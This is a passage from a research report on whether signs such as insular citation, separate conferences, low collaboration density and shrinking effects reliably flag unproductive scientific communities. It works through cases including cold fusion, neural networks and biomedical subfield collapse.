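In the successful fields, separate clusters of co-authors eventually merged into one that contained most of the field. In a follow-up, *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser estimated when this happened. Five fields, including string theory and quantum computing, reached that point when they had between 60 and 178 authors. Two much larger fields, nanotechnology and sustainability science, reached it only when they had more than 5,000. Cold fusion had 1,637 authors and never reached it, so small size alone probably doesn't explain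 its fragmentation.

Bettencourt and Kaiser's explanation is that a new concept or technique gives people something in common to work on. Their collection of quantum computing papers, for example, goes back to 1967, but the field had no common framework until about 1994, and until then its network grew slowly without becoming denser. Then Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, other algorithms followed, and collaboration increased. Someone who had calculated the exponent in 1993 would have wrongly put quantum computing, by then more than 25 years old, in the same class as cold fusion.

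Research on H5N1 influenza, a bird flu that sometimes infects people, would have caused another false alarm. Human infections and the fear of a pandemic drove the field's growth, but its collaboration network barely became denser. The exponent that measures this change in density is 1.05 ± 0.03 for H5N1 and 0.99 ± 0.02 for cold fusion, so the two ranges almost touch. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that H5N1 researchers may not yet have developed concepts that set them apart from people who study other strains. If so, the exponent may be low because their collaborations on other strains fall outside the field's boundary and aren't counted. It is weak evidence of whether the research was useful to the health agencies that needed it.

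The exponent also depends on career customs. Bettencourt and Kaiser propose that young researchers in temporary posts connect distant groups by moving between them. These posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, which may be why the two biomedical fields have lower exponents than the three fields of theoretical physics. If so, a field with hardly any posts for young researchers would have a low exponent whether or not its claims were true.

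Bettencourt and Kaiser called densification a necessary but possibly not a sufficient condition for a successful field, partly because huge collections of papers that don't form a single field also become denser. They were less careful about failure. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009), the journal version of the study, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur concluded that "pathological fields, seemingly, never undergo this transition", although their sample included only one such field. The follow-up added nanotechnology and sustainability science, with exponents of 1.36 and 1.27, but no second pathological field.

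### Separate conferences and journals

Cold fusion researchers have held their own conferences since 1990 and published their own periodical, the *Journal of Condensed Matter Nuclear Science*, since 2007. Parapsychologists, who study supposed abilities such as telepathy, had their own journals much earlier. The Society for Psychical Research in London started its journal in 1884, and J. B. Rhine's group at Duke University founded the *Journal of Parapsychology* in 1937. These examples make dedicated conferences and journals look like a sensible warning sign.

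The main argument for the sign is that a community with its own outlets can avoid hostile referees. The physicist David Goodstein saw a worse problem in cold fusion after its fourth conference, in Hawaii in 1993. Outsiders did not check the papers because they rarely appeared in refereed journals, and insiders did not check them much either because they felt under siege and feared giving critics ammunition. Goodstein thought this allowed cranks to flourish, making things harder for the serious researchers.

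But a separate journal can still publish criticism of its field. The *Journal of Parapsychology* gave the psychologist Ray Hyman, a prominent sceptic, more space than most mainstream journals have given a critic. In 1985 it published his long critique of telepathy experiments, and a year later it published a joint statement in which he and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton agreed on stricter standards for future experiments.

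Dedicated venues are also normal in successful science. Bettencourt and Kaiser list conferences and journals among the things that unify a mature field. Nearly every established specialty has them, so treating their existence alone as a warning sign would produce a very high false-alarm rate. At most, an observer might learn something from how much of a community's work appears only in its own venues.

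Even then, it matters why the work appears there. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that the scientific establishment shut out cold fusion researchers too quickly and too harshly. They point out that most of the failed "replications" of 1989 did not repeat Fleischmann and Pons's experiment, because the pair had not published enough detail for anyone to do so. *Nature* nevertheless became a centre of opposition to the claim, and one of its editors wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended the affair sooner. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate who proposed a mechanism for cold fusion, resigned from the American Physical Society over the contemptuous reviews of his paper. The preprint server arXiv refused papers on the subject for many years.

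Messinger and colleagues conclude that this treatment cut the field off from funding, talent and respect. They do not discuss separate venues as a warning sign, but their account suggests an objection to using them as one. If journals turn a community away, its separate conferences are a result of that rejection, and an observer learns no more from them than from the rejection itself. Messinger and colleagues also dispute a Schwinger biography's claim that the cold fusion conferences were effectively closed to all but true believers. John Huizenga, who co-chaired the US Department of Energy's largely negative review of cold fusion, kept attending them for some years.

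Two of the three authors work in a cold fusion programme funded by the US government, and they describe their history as both incomplete and biased. The dates partly support their account. The conference series began in 1990, after the Department of Energy's panel had advised against special funding in November 1989. But journals were still publishing papers on cold fusion then. Ackermann counted more of them in indexed journals in 1990 than in any other year, although the count does not separate supporters from critics. It fell to 41 in 1994. The field's own journal appeared in 2007, almost two decades too late to serve as a warning.

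The gatekeeping argument does not show that cold fusion works. Google funded about 12 projects to re-examine it, and in 2019 the researchers reported finding no evidence of the effect, but said that nobody had yet properly tested the conditions under which it might occur. The US agency ARPA-E later put about $10 million into eight projects that aim to produce one experiment any laboratory can repeat. Messinger and colleagues find the early reports encouraging.

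Their account also gives reason to doubt the collaboration data. People who fear for their reputations avoid joint papers, and a field without jobs has few young researchers to carry ideas between groups. Some of the isolation was self-imposed, since many cold fusion researchers kept their methods secret in the hope of selling a device. The late Michael McKubre, a leading figure in the field, admitted that he had kept secrets too, and he knew of only one group that had tried to repeat the original experiment exactly. Stigma and secrecy could therefore produce an exponent of 1 even if the effect were real.

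Goodstein may be right, and so may Messinger and colleagues. Rejection can push a community into its own venues, and the lack of outside criticism there can make its work worse. To tell which process is at work, an observer could check whether members still submit papers elsewhere, what reasons referees give for rejecting them, and whether critics attend the community's meetings and review for its journal. These questions also apply to alignment research, which has its own forums and workshops.

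### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Nearly all advanced AI now uses neural networks, but for decades most AI researchers preferred programs that followed explicit rules and logic. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, write that supporters of this "symbolic" approach long "mocked and ostracized" neural network research. An outsider applying the five signs to it in about 2005 would have found several.

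The community relied on a patron, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which began supporting Geoffrey Hinton in 1987, when scepticism was widespread and money was scarce. In 2004 it approved a programme proposed by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, which Hinton led for ten years and Yann LeCun also joined. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes how the programme started its own summer school in 2005 with 28 participants. The article is CIFAR's own account of its most famous success, but it mentions that Hinton also had money from a Canadian research council.

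The record on venues is more complicated. Neural network researchers had a conference, NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), which first met in 1987, but it gradually became a general machine learning conference. Corfield (2006) reported in *Back from NIPS 2006* that neural networks had seemed finished, replaced by newer techniques called kernel methods, until a way of training networks with many layers revived interest. A year later, supporters of these "deep" networks held a workshop with separate registration the afternoon before the official NIPS workshops. According to a comment on the blog post *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, the NIPS organisers had rejected their proposal.

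Bengio and LeCun later founded the International Conference on Learning Representations. The computer science database dblp's *ICLR Workshop 2014* (2014) lists the 2014 meeting as the second, so the conference began after the breakthrough of 2012. The conference was a sign of growth, but the separate workshop looks more like the result of a refusal. Messinger and colleagues' account would explain cold fusion's meetings the same way.

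There is also some evidence of insularity. Cardon and colleagues mapped the 100 most-cited authors in papers that mention artificial intelligence, linking those often cited together. The authors fell into two tight clusters, with the symbolic researchers as much of a cluster as their rivals. The map covers papers up to 2018, so it doesn't show how separate the camps were in 2005. In 2015 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complained, in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun "heavily cite each other". Schmidhuber was claiming credit for rival work at the time and did not compare their citations with anyone else's.

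Outside adoption was limited, but banks were already using LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. An observer who looked for products would have found this, even though other AI researchers might have said the approach was dead.

In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years the technique spread through the technology industry. The neural-network community would have shown three or four of the warning signs, yet it turned out to be one of the most productive in the history of computing.

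In 2005, neural network research and cold fusion research both had a poor reputation, loyal patrons and meetings of their own, but only neural network researchers could show their results to a sceptic. Anyone could run a neural network on a public collection of handwritten digits and count its errors, so the field would not have shown the warning sign of results that fail to hold up. Cold fusion researchers had no comparable test. At a 2021 workshop on the subject, ARPA-E noted that the field still lacked a widely accepted experiment that worked on demand.

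### Papers that outsiders discovered decades later

Neural networks might be a rare exception, so it would help to know how often researchers ignore good work for a long time. Nobody has counted neglected communities, but researchers have counted neglected papers, which bibliometricians call "sleeping beauties". In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences for them, using a score that needs no arbitrary threshold.

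To calculate the score, they draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year t up to the peak, they subtract the actual citations c(t) from the height of the line ℓ(t), then divide by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum of these numbers is the beauty coefficient:

B = Σ (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next year, its peak year. The line rises by 2 a year, the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and B is 90. If the 20 citations came after 50 years instead, B would be 490. A paper whose citations grow steadily from the start scores 0.

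The scores form a continuous range, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Chance doesn't explain the high scores. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping their order in time, no paper scored above 30, whereas the top 1,000 papers in the full collection all scored at least 318. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, whose citations rose sharply starting in 2002. The top 15 also include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, and a 1916 paper by Irving Langmuir, the critic of pathological science.

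The new readers were mostly in other disciplines, which supplied at least three quarters of the citations for about 80% of the top 1,000 papers. So a lack of outside use, even over several decades, does not prove that outsiders will never use a result.

However, these findings are about papers, and a neglected paper need not come from a neglected community. Einstein and Langmuir were among the most respected scientists of their time. Researchers may also have used methods from some of the old papers all along without citing them, because they learned the methods from textbooks. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against judging a single result by its early citations than against judging a whole community by 20 years without users.

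Long neglect is still a bad sign on average. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that for papers with almost no citations, the chance of revival falls steeply as the neglect lengthens. For papers that attract a few citations a year, the length of the wait matters less. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined papers that were revived after long neglect, and found no relation between their citation rate during the neglect and their later scientific or technological impact. It also found that patents cite these "sleeping beauties" more often than normal papers, in some cases before other scientists notice them. Checking patents as well as papers would catch some of the outside use that an ordinary citation count misses.

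### Choosing cases after the outcome

All these studies began with a known outcome and looked backwards. They can still refute any claim that a sign is infallible, because one good counterexample is enough. Polywater is a counterexample to the idea that failing research always stays within one discipline. Quantum computing shows that a fragmented field may just not have found its central idea yet, and neural networks show that a productive community can have a bad reputation and a loyal patron for years.

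Such studies cannot show how often a sign is right. Even if Bettencourt and Kaiser's fields were a random sample, there were too few of them. The only failed field had an exponent of about 1, but at 95% confidence this is compatible with as few as 5% of failed fields having one. None of the seven successful fields had one, which is compatible at the same confidence level with a false-alarm rate of up to 35%. Adding the two later successes lowers that limit to 28%. A rate of 30% was enough to make most alarms false in the earlier example of 1,000 communities. The count of zero also depends on measuring quantum computing after its breakthrough.

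The sample also cannot show how common failure is, because Bettencourt and Kaiser chose its one failure and seven successes. They note that most new research directions lead nowhere, and without a realistic failure rate, nobody can calculate the chance that a flagged community is unproductive.

Polywater and cold fusion are also unusual because they became notorious by promising something spectacular and collapsing in public. Candidate-gene research on depression did neither and appeared in ordinary psychiatry journals, so a checklist based on cold fusion would probably have missed it. The famous successes are unusual too. People tell the story of neural networks because the networks eventually worked. Some other neglected communities of the 1990s presumably had patrons and summer schools and came to nothing, but no one has written their history.

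Hindsight even affects which papers a researcher counts. Bettencourt and Kaiser could find early papers on quantum computing because the field later succeeded and experts knew what to search for. An observer in 1980 could not have drawn the network they drew in 2008. Bettencourt and Kaiser think finding the first papers of a new field without knowing how it later developed is "probably impossible", because those papers still use the vocabulary of older fields.

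Estimating a false-alarm rate requires a different design. Researchers would use a fixed rule to list every field that existed in, say, 1990, including those since forgotten, and measure the signs in each using only papers published by that year. They would then check which fields had, by 2010, produced results that held up or that outsiders had used.

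## Large citation studies of insular fields and outside use

Kang and colleagues came close to this design. They used a fixed rule to list 28,504 subfields of biomedicine, measured how far each one's research spread each year, and recorded whether its citations later collapsed. We can roughly estimate from their figures how often a citation-based alarm is wrong, but only for one kind of failure, a sudden loss of citations.

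### Shares, size and distance

The simplest measure of insularity is the share of a community's citations that stay inside it. *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading* (2012) calculated a similar ratio for 221 fields by dividing each field's citations to itself by the citations it "exports". In 2009 the ratio was 0.43 for education research and 0.07 for experimental medicine. Most fields with low ratios lie where two or more disciplines meet. The paper describes most fields as "predominantly self-citers", so a high share means little without a comparison to other fields.

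Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, used a more careful share to study economics. They treated each discipline as a set of journals and calculated the share of citations that go from discipline d to discipline d′:

share(d → d′) = Σ w(j) × s(j, d′)

Here s(j, d′) is the fraction of journal j's citations that go to discipline d′. The weight w(j) is larger for journals that the discipline's leading journals cite often, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a discipline has a major journal with a weight of 0.8 that sends 10% of its citations to economics, and a minor one with a weight of 0.2 that sends 30%. The share is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 14%. Without the weights, it would be 20%, because the minor journal would count as much as the major one.

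Shares also depend on a community's size. If members write a fraction p of the literature relevant to their work and cite that literature at random, a fraction p of their citations will go to one another. A simple correction for an observed share s is

excess insularity = (s − p) / (1 − p)

This score is 0 if members cite at random and 1 if they cite only one another. A large community that writes half of the relevant literature and gives itself 60% of its citations scores 0.20. A small one that writes 2% of the literature and gives itself 40% of its citations scores 0.39, so it is more insular despite citing itself at a lower rate.

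The weak point is p, because someone has to decide which literature is relevant. If the small community writes 2% of all papers in its discipline but 20% of those on its topic, its score is 0.39 when the whole discipline counts as relevant and 0.25 when only the topic does. Someone who wants the community to look open can choose the narrower definition.

Distance-based measures do not require a boundary around the community. A computer program represents each paper as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar papers have similar lists. The usual distance between two papers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. *A small world of citations?* (2011) instead examined how close citing and cited authors are in collaboration networks.

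Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, illustrate these distances with a famous 1996 paper on how fruit flies fight fungal infections. Another paper on fruit fly immunity is 0.334 away from it, one on immunity in mammals is 0.575 away, and one from a largely unrelated area of biomedicine is 0.738 away. When a language model rewrote the 1996 paper's abstract in plainer words, the new version was 0.196 away from the original. Wording alone therefore accounts for some of the distance between papers, and small differences between two communities may mean nothing.

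### Insularity and outside use are mostly one measurement

If an observer measures both citation insularity and lack of outside use with citations, the two signs overlap almost completely. Let W be the number of citations from members to members, O the number from members to outside work, and U the number from outsiders to members' work. Then:

- outgoing insularity = W / (W + O)
- incoming insularity = W / (W + U)
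- outside-use share = U / (W + U)

Incoming insularity and the outside-use share always add up to 100%, so reporting them as two separate warnings counts the same fact twice. If a community's papers receive 900 citations and 810 come from members, its incoming insularity is 90% and its outside-use share is 10%.

Treating incoming insularity and outside use as independent can cause a large error. In the earlier example of 1,000 communities, it would raise the estimated chance that a community is unproductive from the correct 23% to 44%.

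Counting outside citations per paper, instead of measuring their share of all citations, helps a little. If members start citing one another twice as often, the outside share falls even if outsiders cite the work as much as before, while the count per paper stays the same. But an independent second warning has to come from a different kind of record, such as patents, products or treatment guidelines.

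A field can be insular in what its members read and still be widely read by other fields, as economics shows. Critics have long called economists insular, and Angrist and colleagues tested this claim using citations between economics and 16 other disciplines from 1970 to 2015. Economists cited other social sciences less than political scientists and sociologists did, but economics was the most cited social science in seven of the 16 disciplines and tied for first in two more. It received about 13% of the citations in operations research, just under 30% of those in finance, and about 2% of those in public health.

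Since about 1990, psychologists have cited the other social sciences less than economists have. Yet psychology is the most influential social science in marketing and management, and it is more influential than economics in medicine, public health and physics. A test that flagged fields for citing others too little would have flagged psychology first, even though many other disciplines use its results.

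Angrist and colleagues think citations from outsiders are better evidence of real interest than citations from colleagues, who may be following a fashion or paying respect to potential referees. They also correct for the citing discipline's habits. Sociologists might cite economics more than political scientists do because they cite every social science more, so the fair comparison is between how often sociologists cite economics and how often they cite, for example, psychology. Without this correction, a community that mostly serves a discipline with short reference lists or little interest in outsiders would look useless.

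These results cover only journals, so they miss books, which matter more in sociology and political science. The comparison also leaves out most engineering fields because engineers rely on conference papers. Citations that criticise a result count as much as those that build on it. The averages also describe whole disciplines, which are much larger than research communities. Sociologists cite economics research on labour, marketing scholars cite economics research on industries, and computer scientists cite microeconomics. A small group that nobody outside reads could exist within such a discipline without affecting the averages, as the search for candidate genes did within psychiatry.

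### Measuring diffusion in 28,504 subfields

Kang and colleagues studied subfields, which are closer in scale to a research community. They defined each subfield as one article by an elite biomedical scientist plus the papers that PubMed, the main database of medical research, lists as similar to it. Together, the subfields contain nearly 1.9 million papers, which have received more than 80 million citations.

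They then trained embeddings to place papers in two spaces, each with 100 dimensions. In the scientific space, papers are close together if they have similar medical subject headings, the standard index terms for biomedical research. In the social space, papers are close together if their authors write with each other or with the same people. If two teams study the same heart cells but have never had a co-author in common, their papers will be close in the scientific space and far apart in the social one.

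Kang and colleagues calculated a subfield's diffusion index for a given year by averaging the distances between the subfield's papers and the papers that cited them in that year or the year before. If a subfield had only three citations, at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, its index would be 0.4. Each subfield has one scientific and one social index per year.

Two papers illustrate what the index adds to a citation count. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group published evidence that the human heart contains stem cells that might repair it. The paper had 887 citations by the end of 2019, about 490 of them (55%) from its first five years. The paper on cancer immunotherapy described earlier had about 290 after five years, so someone judging by citations would have preferred the heart research.

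The distances showed the opposite pattern. Later citations of the immunotherapy paper came from more distant work, with a correlation between time and distance of 0.48 in the scientific space and 0.47 in the social space. For the heart paper, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.01, which is no measurable spread. Kang and colleagues chose this pair knowing how both lines of research had turned out, so it illustrates the measure but doesn't test it. Testing it requires seeing whether the index works for thousands of subfields that they did not choose for their outcomes.

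### How they defined and predicted collapse

Kang and colleagues defined a collapse as a drop in citations that is extreme by the subfield's own standards. For each year t, they took the change in citations over two years, c(t) − c(t − 2). They subtracted the subfield's average two-year change and divided by the standard deviation of its changes:

z = (change − average change) / standard deviation

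They then pooled the scores of all subfields and marked the lowest 0.5%, those below −2.64. For example, a subfield whose citations usually rise by 4 over two years, with a standard deviation of 30, would score −2.8 if it instead lost 80 over two years. A subfield counted as collapsed if it had a marked score and its average score afterward was negative, which excludes subfields that soon recovered. By this definition, 4,480 subfields (15.7%) collapsed.

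The score measures change relative to each subfield's own history, so the same score can reflect a change that is small or large in absolute terms. A subfield with a standard deviation of 5 can count as collapsed after losing about 13 citations, while one with a standard deviation of 50 has to lose about 130.

To see whether diffusion predicted collapse, Kang and colleagues first used a Kaplan–Meier model, a standard way to estimate how long patients survive in medical research. It multiplies the chances of surviving each year. If 2% of the subfields still at risk collapse in one year and 1% in the next, then 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, survive both. They ranked subfields by diffusion in the previous year, comparing only subfields of the same age in the same calendar year. At age 20, 77.5% of the least socially diffused tenth had avoided collapse, compared with 90.9% of the most diffused tenth.

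Small or fast-growing subfields might differ in diffusion and in their risk of collapse for some other reason. Kang and colleagues therefore fitted a second model of this form, in which p is the probability that a subfield collapses in a given year:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₁ × social diffusion + β₂ × scientific diffusion + controls

The controls include a subfield's age, size, growth, past and recent citations, and how much a few papers dominate those citations. Diffusion is measured in standard deviations, and the estimate of β₁ is −0.277. A subfield one standard deviation below the mean therefore has log odds of collapse 2 × 0.277 = 0.554 higher than a subfield one standard deviation above it. Its odds of collapse are e^0.554 ≈ 1.74 times as high, an increase of 74% (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). The same calculation for scientific diffusion, where β₂ is −0.204, gives an increase of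 about 50%.

The 74% increase is relative to a low yearly chance of collapse. In the middle group, 13.7% of subfields collapsed by age 20, or about 0.7% a year. Around that average, a 74% increase is roughly the difference between a 0.55% and a 0.96% chance of collapse each year.

Kang and colleagues offer a reason why social diffusion predicts more than scientific diffusion. A breast cancer treatment is no worse for being irrelevant to heart disease, so a good result may stay within one topic. But if other teams on that topic don't use it, the result may depend on assumptions, methods or equipment that only the original group shares.

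Fraud seems to explain little of the pattern. A retraction notice in a subfield had no detectable relationship with collapse once the model included the other variables, so Anversa's case is unusual. Collapse was more common in subfields where elite scientists wrote a larger share of the papers.

The main result may also have a less interesting explanation. If most of a subfield's citations come from a few connected teams, its citations will drop sharply when those teams retire or change topic, whether or not the results were right. The study does not control for the number of separate teams that cite a subfield, so it can't distinguish this explanation from a loss of confidence in the research.

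### An approximate alarm test

We can use the survival figures to estimate how well the index would work as a warning if it flagged the 100 subfields with the lowest social diffusion out of 1,000.

| Social diffusion | Subfields | Avoided collapse by age 20 | Expected collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth (flagged) | 100 | 77.5% | 22.5 |
| Middle | 800 | 86.3% | 109.6 |
| Highest tenth | 100 | 90.9% | 9.1 |
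| All | 1,000 | 85.9% | 141.2 |

The alarm catches about 22 of roughly 141 collapses, a sensitivity of 16%. It also raises about 78 false alarms, flagging 9% of the subfields that never collapse. A flagged subfield has a 22.5% chance of collapse, compared with 14.1% for all subfields.

The calculation is approximate because the table treats the groups as fixed, whereas Kang and colleagues recalculated the ranks every year, so a subfield could move between groups. The data also end in 2019, before some subfields had reached age 20, and the survival model estimates what would have happened to them.

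Even so, low diffusion is too weak a warning sign to justify closing a subfield, and is better suited to choosing which subfields to review. A funder who reviewed 100 subfields at random would find about 14 that were going to collapse, while one who reviewed the 100 least diffused would find about 22. The extra eight might be worth finding if a review is cheap and leads to something useful, such as paying an unconnected laboratory to repeat the main experiment.

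The absence of an alarm is little reassurance, because the 900 unflagged subfields have a 13.2% chance of collapse, almost the same as the average. High diffusion is a somewhat better sign of health, since only 9.1% of the most diffused tenth of subfields collapsed.

The sample affects all these numbers. Every subfield began with a paper by an elite scientist, so the sample leaves out obscure communities that no such scientist joined. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they redefined the subfields by position in the scientific space, and when they used stricter definitions of collapse that counted 2,297 or 918 subfields as collapsed. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one arbitrary choice, but they all use the same biomedical literature.

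### Losing citations and being unproductive

Self-sustaining communities do not collapse, so a sudden loss of citations is the wrong sign to look for when trying to find them, as is a rise and fall in papers like the one on polywater. The 78 false alarms may therefore include the insular subfields that most need detecting, whose members went on citing one another for decades.

Some of the 22 correct alarms may also be misleading. Citations can fall because researchers have solved a problem, found a better method or absorbed a result so thoroughly that they no longer cite it. For example, a study of citations alone would have counted invariant theory as a failure.

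Kang and colleagues have some evidence that collapse is usually bad, since collapsed subfields were less likely to lead to clinical applications. However, they estimated whether research was likely to reach patients and did not count treatments that did. Kang (2024) calls this measure "approximate potential to clinical translation" in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study. The analysis also relates clinical potential to collapse, so it does not show directly that subfields with low diffusion produce fewer treatments.

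Funding followed a different pattern from citations. By the end of 2019, the median collapsed subfield had received six new grants since its collapse, and more than 80% had received at least one. If funding had kept declining at its pre-collapse rate, new grants would have stopped within three years. Even by this study's standard, most collapsed subfields were therefore partly self-sustaining.

The US National Institutes of Health spent at least $588 million on research into heart repair with adult stem cells, according to Reuters' *The Anversa lab's legacy*. It spent more than $249 million of this after March 2013, when the government already knew of allegations that Anversa's laboratory had fabricated data. Not all of the money was wasted, because some researchers used more rigorous methods and found mechanisms that others could reproduce. Kang and colleagues note that the collapse damaged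 those researchers too.

### Replication as an outcome

A better test would compare a field's insularity with how often its results are true. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, did something close to this. They took 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene, and looked up the same drugs and genes in LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots ran a huge number of experiments without regard to what anyone had published. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

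This is a lenient standard, since a random guess would get the direction right about half the time. Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Among effects that were consistent across cells and doses in the robot experiments, 60.4% replicated.

To study the communities behind the claims, Danchev and colleagues used 2,493 consistent effects that at least two papers had reported. They measured how much the authors of each pair of papers overlap by dividing the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors. Social independence is the proportion of the maximum possible overlap that is missing:

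independence = (number of pairs − sum of overlaps) / number of pairs

Suppose three papers support a claim. A, B and C wrote the first, A, B and D wrote the second, and E and F wrote the third. The first two papers share two of their four authors, an overlap of 0.5, and the other two pairs share none. Independence is (3 − 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.83. Danchev and colleagues calculated the independence of methods and of reference lists in the same way. They also measured centralisation, which is high when one or a few people write most of the papers on a claim and everyone else writes only one.

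The most socially independent claims had 6.31 times the odds of replicating that the least independent claims had. The most centralised claims had 0.36 times the odds of the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, a claim from the most centralised would have a 52% chance, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

The independence of reference lists is the measure closest to citation insularity, because members of an insular community tend to cite the same earlier work. The odds of replication were 5.53 times as high at one end of this scale as at the other, with a wide 95% confidence interval (2.58 to 11.84). That ratio comes from a model that considers this measure alone. When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the differences.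 Shared references may be a symptom of a few people dominating the research, in which case an observer could learn more by counting authors than by analysing citations.

Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence when they come from a centralised community. Pairs of papers that shared authors agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs that didn't. Widely supported claims from decentralised communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating than those from centralised ones. A widely supported claim from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

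Kang found a similar pattern in randomised clinical trials, which are supposed to be hard for researchers to influence. The data came from 1,962 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical trials. Trials by socially close researchers gave more similar results than trials by distant ones, and distant researchers were more likely to challenge a statistically significant finding.

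Both studies link closeness to a problem other than lost citations, so they are better evidence for the sign than the collapse of subfields. But Danchev and colleagues studied individual claims, most of them with only two or three papers, and the same odds may not apply to a community with hundreds of members. They also measured shared authorship more directly than insular citation. Their result is compatible with the rising co-authorship exponents of successful fields, because people in a well-connected field can still test a claim in separate teams.

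The explanation Duede and Evans (2024) propose in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* also implies that false alarms are unavoidable. As scientists come to share problems, data and methods, they understand and trust one another's work more, and each confirmation makes them more certain. But these confirmations are weaker evidence because they repeat the same assumptions. Yet scientists who share nothing cannot judge or trust one another's results. A discipline needs some agreement about methods to function, so progress requires some insularity, and the evidence does not show how much is too much.

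James Evans of the University of Chicago is an author of three of these works and supervised the fourth, Kang's thesis. By their own argument, confirmation from an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another study from this group.

### Outside use is declining in general

Recent biomedical ideas spread less widely beyond their original field than older ones did, so any test of outside use in biomedicine needs a baseline that accounts for this change. Berkes and Gaetani identified more than 42,000 new scientific concepts that appeared in biomedical abstracts between 1980 and 2009. For each concept, they measured the distance between the papers that used it within a year of its first appearance and the papers that used it within ten years. The median distance was about 0.06 lower for concepts from 2009 than for those from 1980, or roughly half a standard deviation.

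A shift of this size would make a fixed threshold unreliable. If the distances were normally distributed with the same spread in both years, a threshold that flagged the narrowest 10% of concepts from 1980 would flag about 21% of those from 2009, regardless of the quality of the new ideas.

Berkes and Gaetani's method is also a good example of how to correct for a baseline. If all biomedical papers had become more alike, the distance between any two would have shrunk, and the decline could have been an illusion. To check this, they replaced the papers that used each concept with random papers from the same years and subject areas, and measured the distances again. These distances rose slightly over the period, so growing similarity does not explain the decline. They also compared only concepts with similar numbers of introducing and adopting papers, which removes much of the effect of size.

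An observer could test a research community in the same way. The community's outside use would be its distance to the papers that cite it, minus its average distance to random papers from the same years and topics. A negative number would be normal, since people mostly cite related work, so the observer would compare it with the numbers for other communities of the same age and size.

Berkes and Gaetani attribute much of the decline to language. The share of common words in abstracts that introduced new concepts fell from 83.4% in 1980–1994 to 79.3% in 1995–2009, and concepts introduced in more technical language spread less widely. More useful ideas might be easier to describe, so they also compared how different fields adopted the same concept. Fields that already used more of the words in the original abstracts were more likely to adopt it. A one-standard-deviation increase in familiar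 words raised the chance of at least one adoption by more than five percentage points.

Low outside use may therefore mean that outsiders can't read the work. The 1996 paper on fruit flies is more technical than most in the sample, but it contributed to the research for which Jules Hoffmann shared the Nobel Prize in 2011. Low outside use will be a false alarm more often for communities whose work is hard to read, which probably affects mathematical and highly specialised research most. An easy test is for a community to rewrite its main results in plain language. If outsiders still don't use them, the language was probably not the main obstacle.

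The trend may differ outside biomedicine. Berkes and Gaetani counted only users within the health and life sciences, so they would have missed a biological idea that spread to computing. Angrist and colleagues found that other disciplines cited economics more often over roughly the same decades, and that much of the increase came from interest in empirical work. A threshold based on biomedicine would be too strict or too lenient for economics, depending on the year.

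Kang and colleagues avoid the problem of a moving baseline by ranking each subfield only against others of the same age in the same year. But this ranking always flags a tenth of the subfields, even in good decades, and cannot detect a decline that affects all of them at once.

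## Meta-analyses of effects that shrink over time

If the reported effects on one question keep getting smaller, the early ones were probably too large, and the effect may not exist. This decline effect bears more directly on whether a community's results are true than citation records, which show only who uses them. But effects also shrink in sound fields, so the value at which they stop shrinking matters more than the decline itself.

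### Why early effects are too large

The first studies of a question are often small, which makes their results noisy. Journals prefer statistically significant results, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5% of the time. In a small study, only a large estimate meets this standard.

Suppose a treatment has a true effect size of 0.2 and researchers test it with n people in each of two groups. The standard error, which measures the typical chance error in the estimate, is roughly √(2/n). An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero:

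smallest significant estimate ≈ 1.96 × √(2/n)

| | 25 people per group | 200 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Smallest significant estimate | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a significant result | 11% | 52% |
| Average significant positive estimate | 0.69 | 0.28 |

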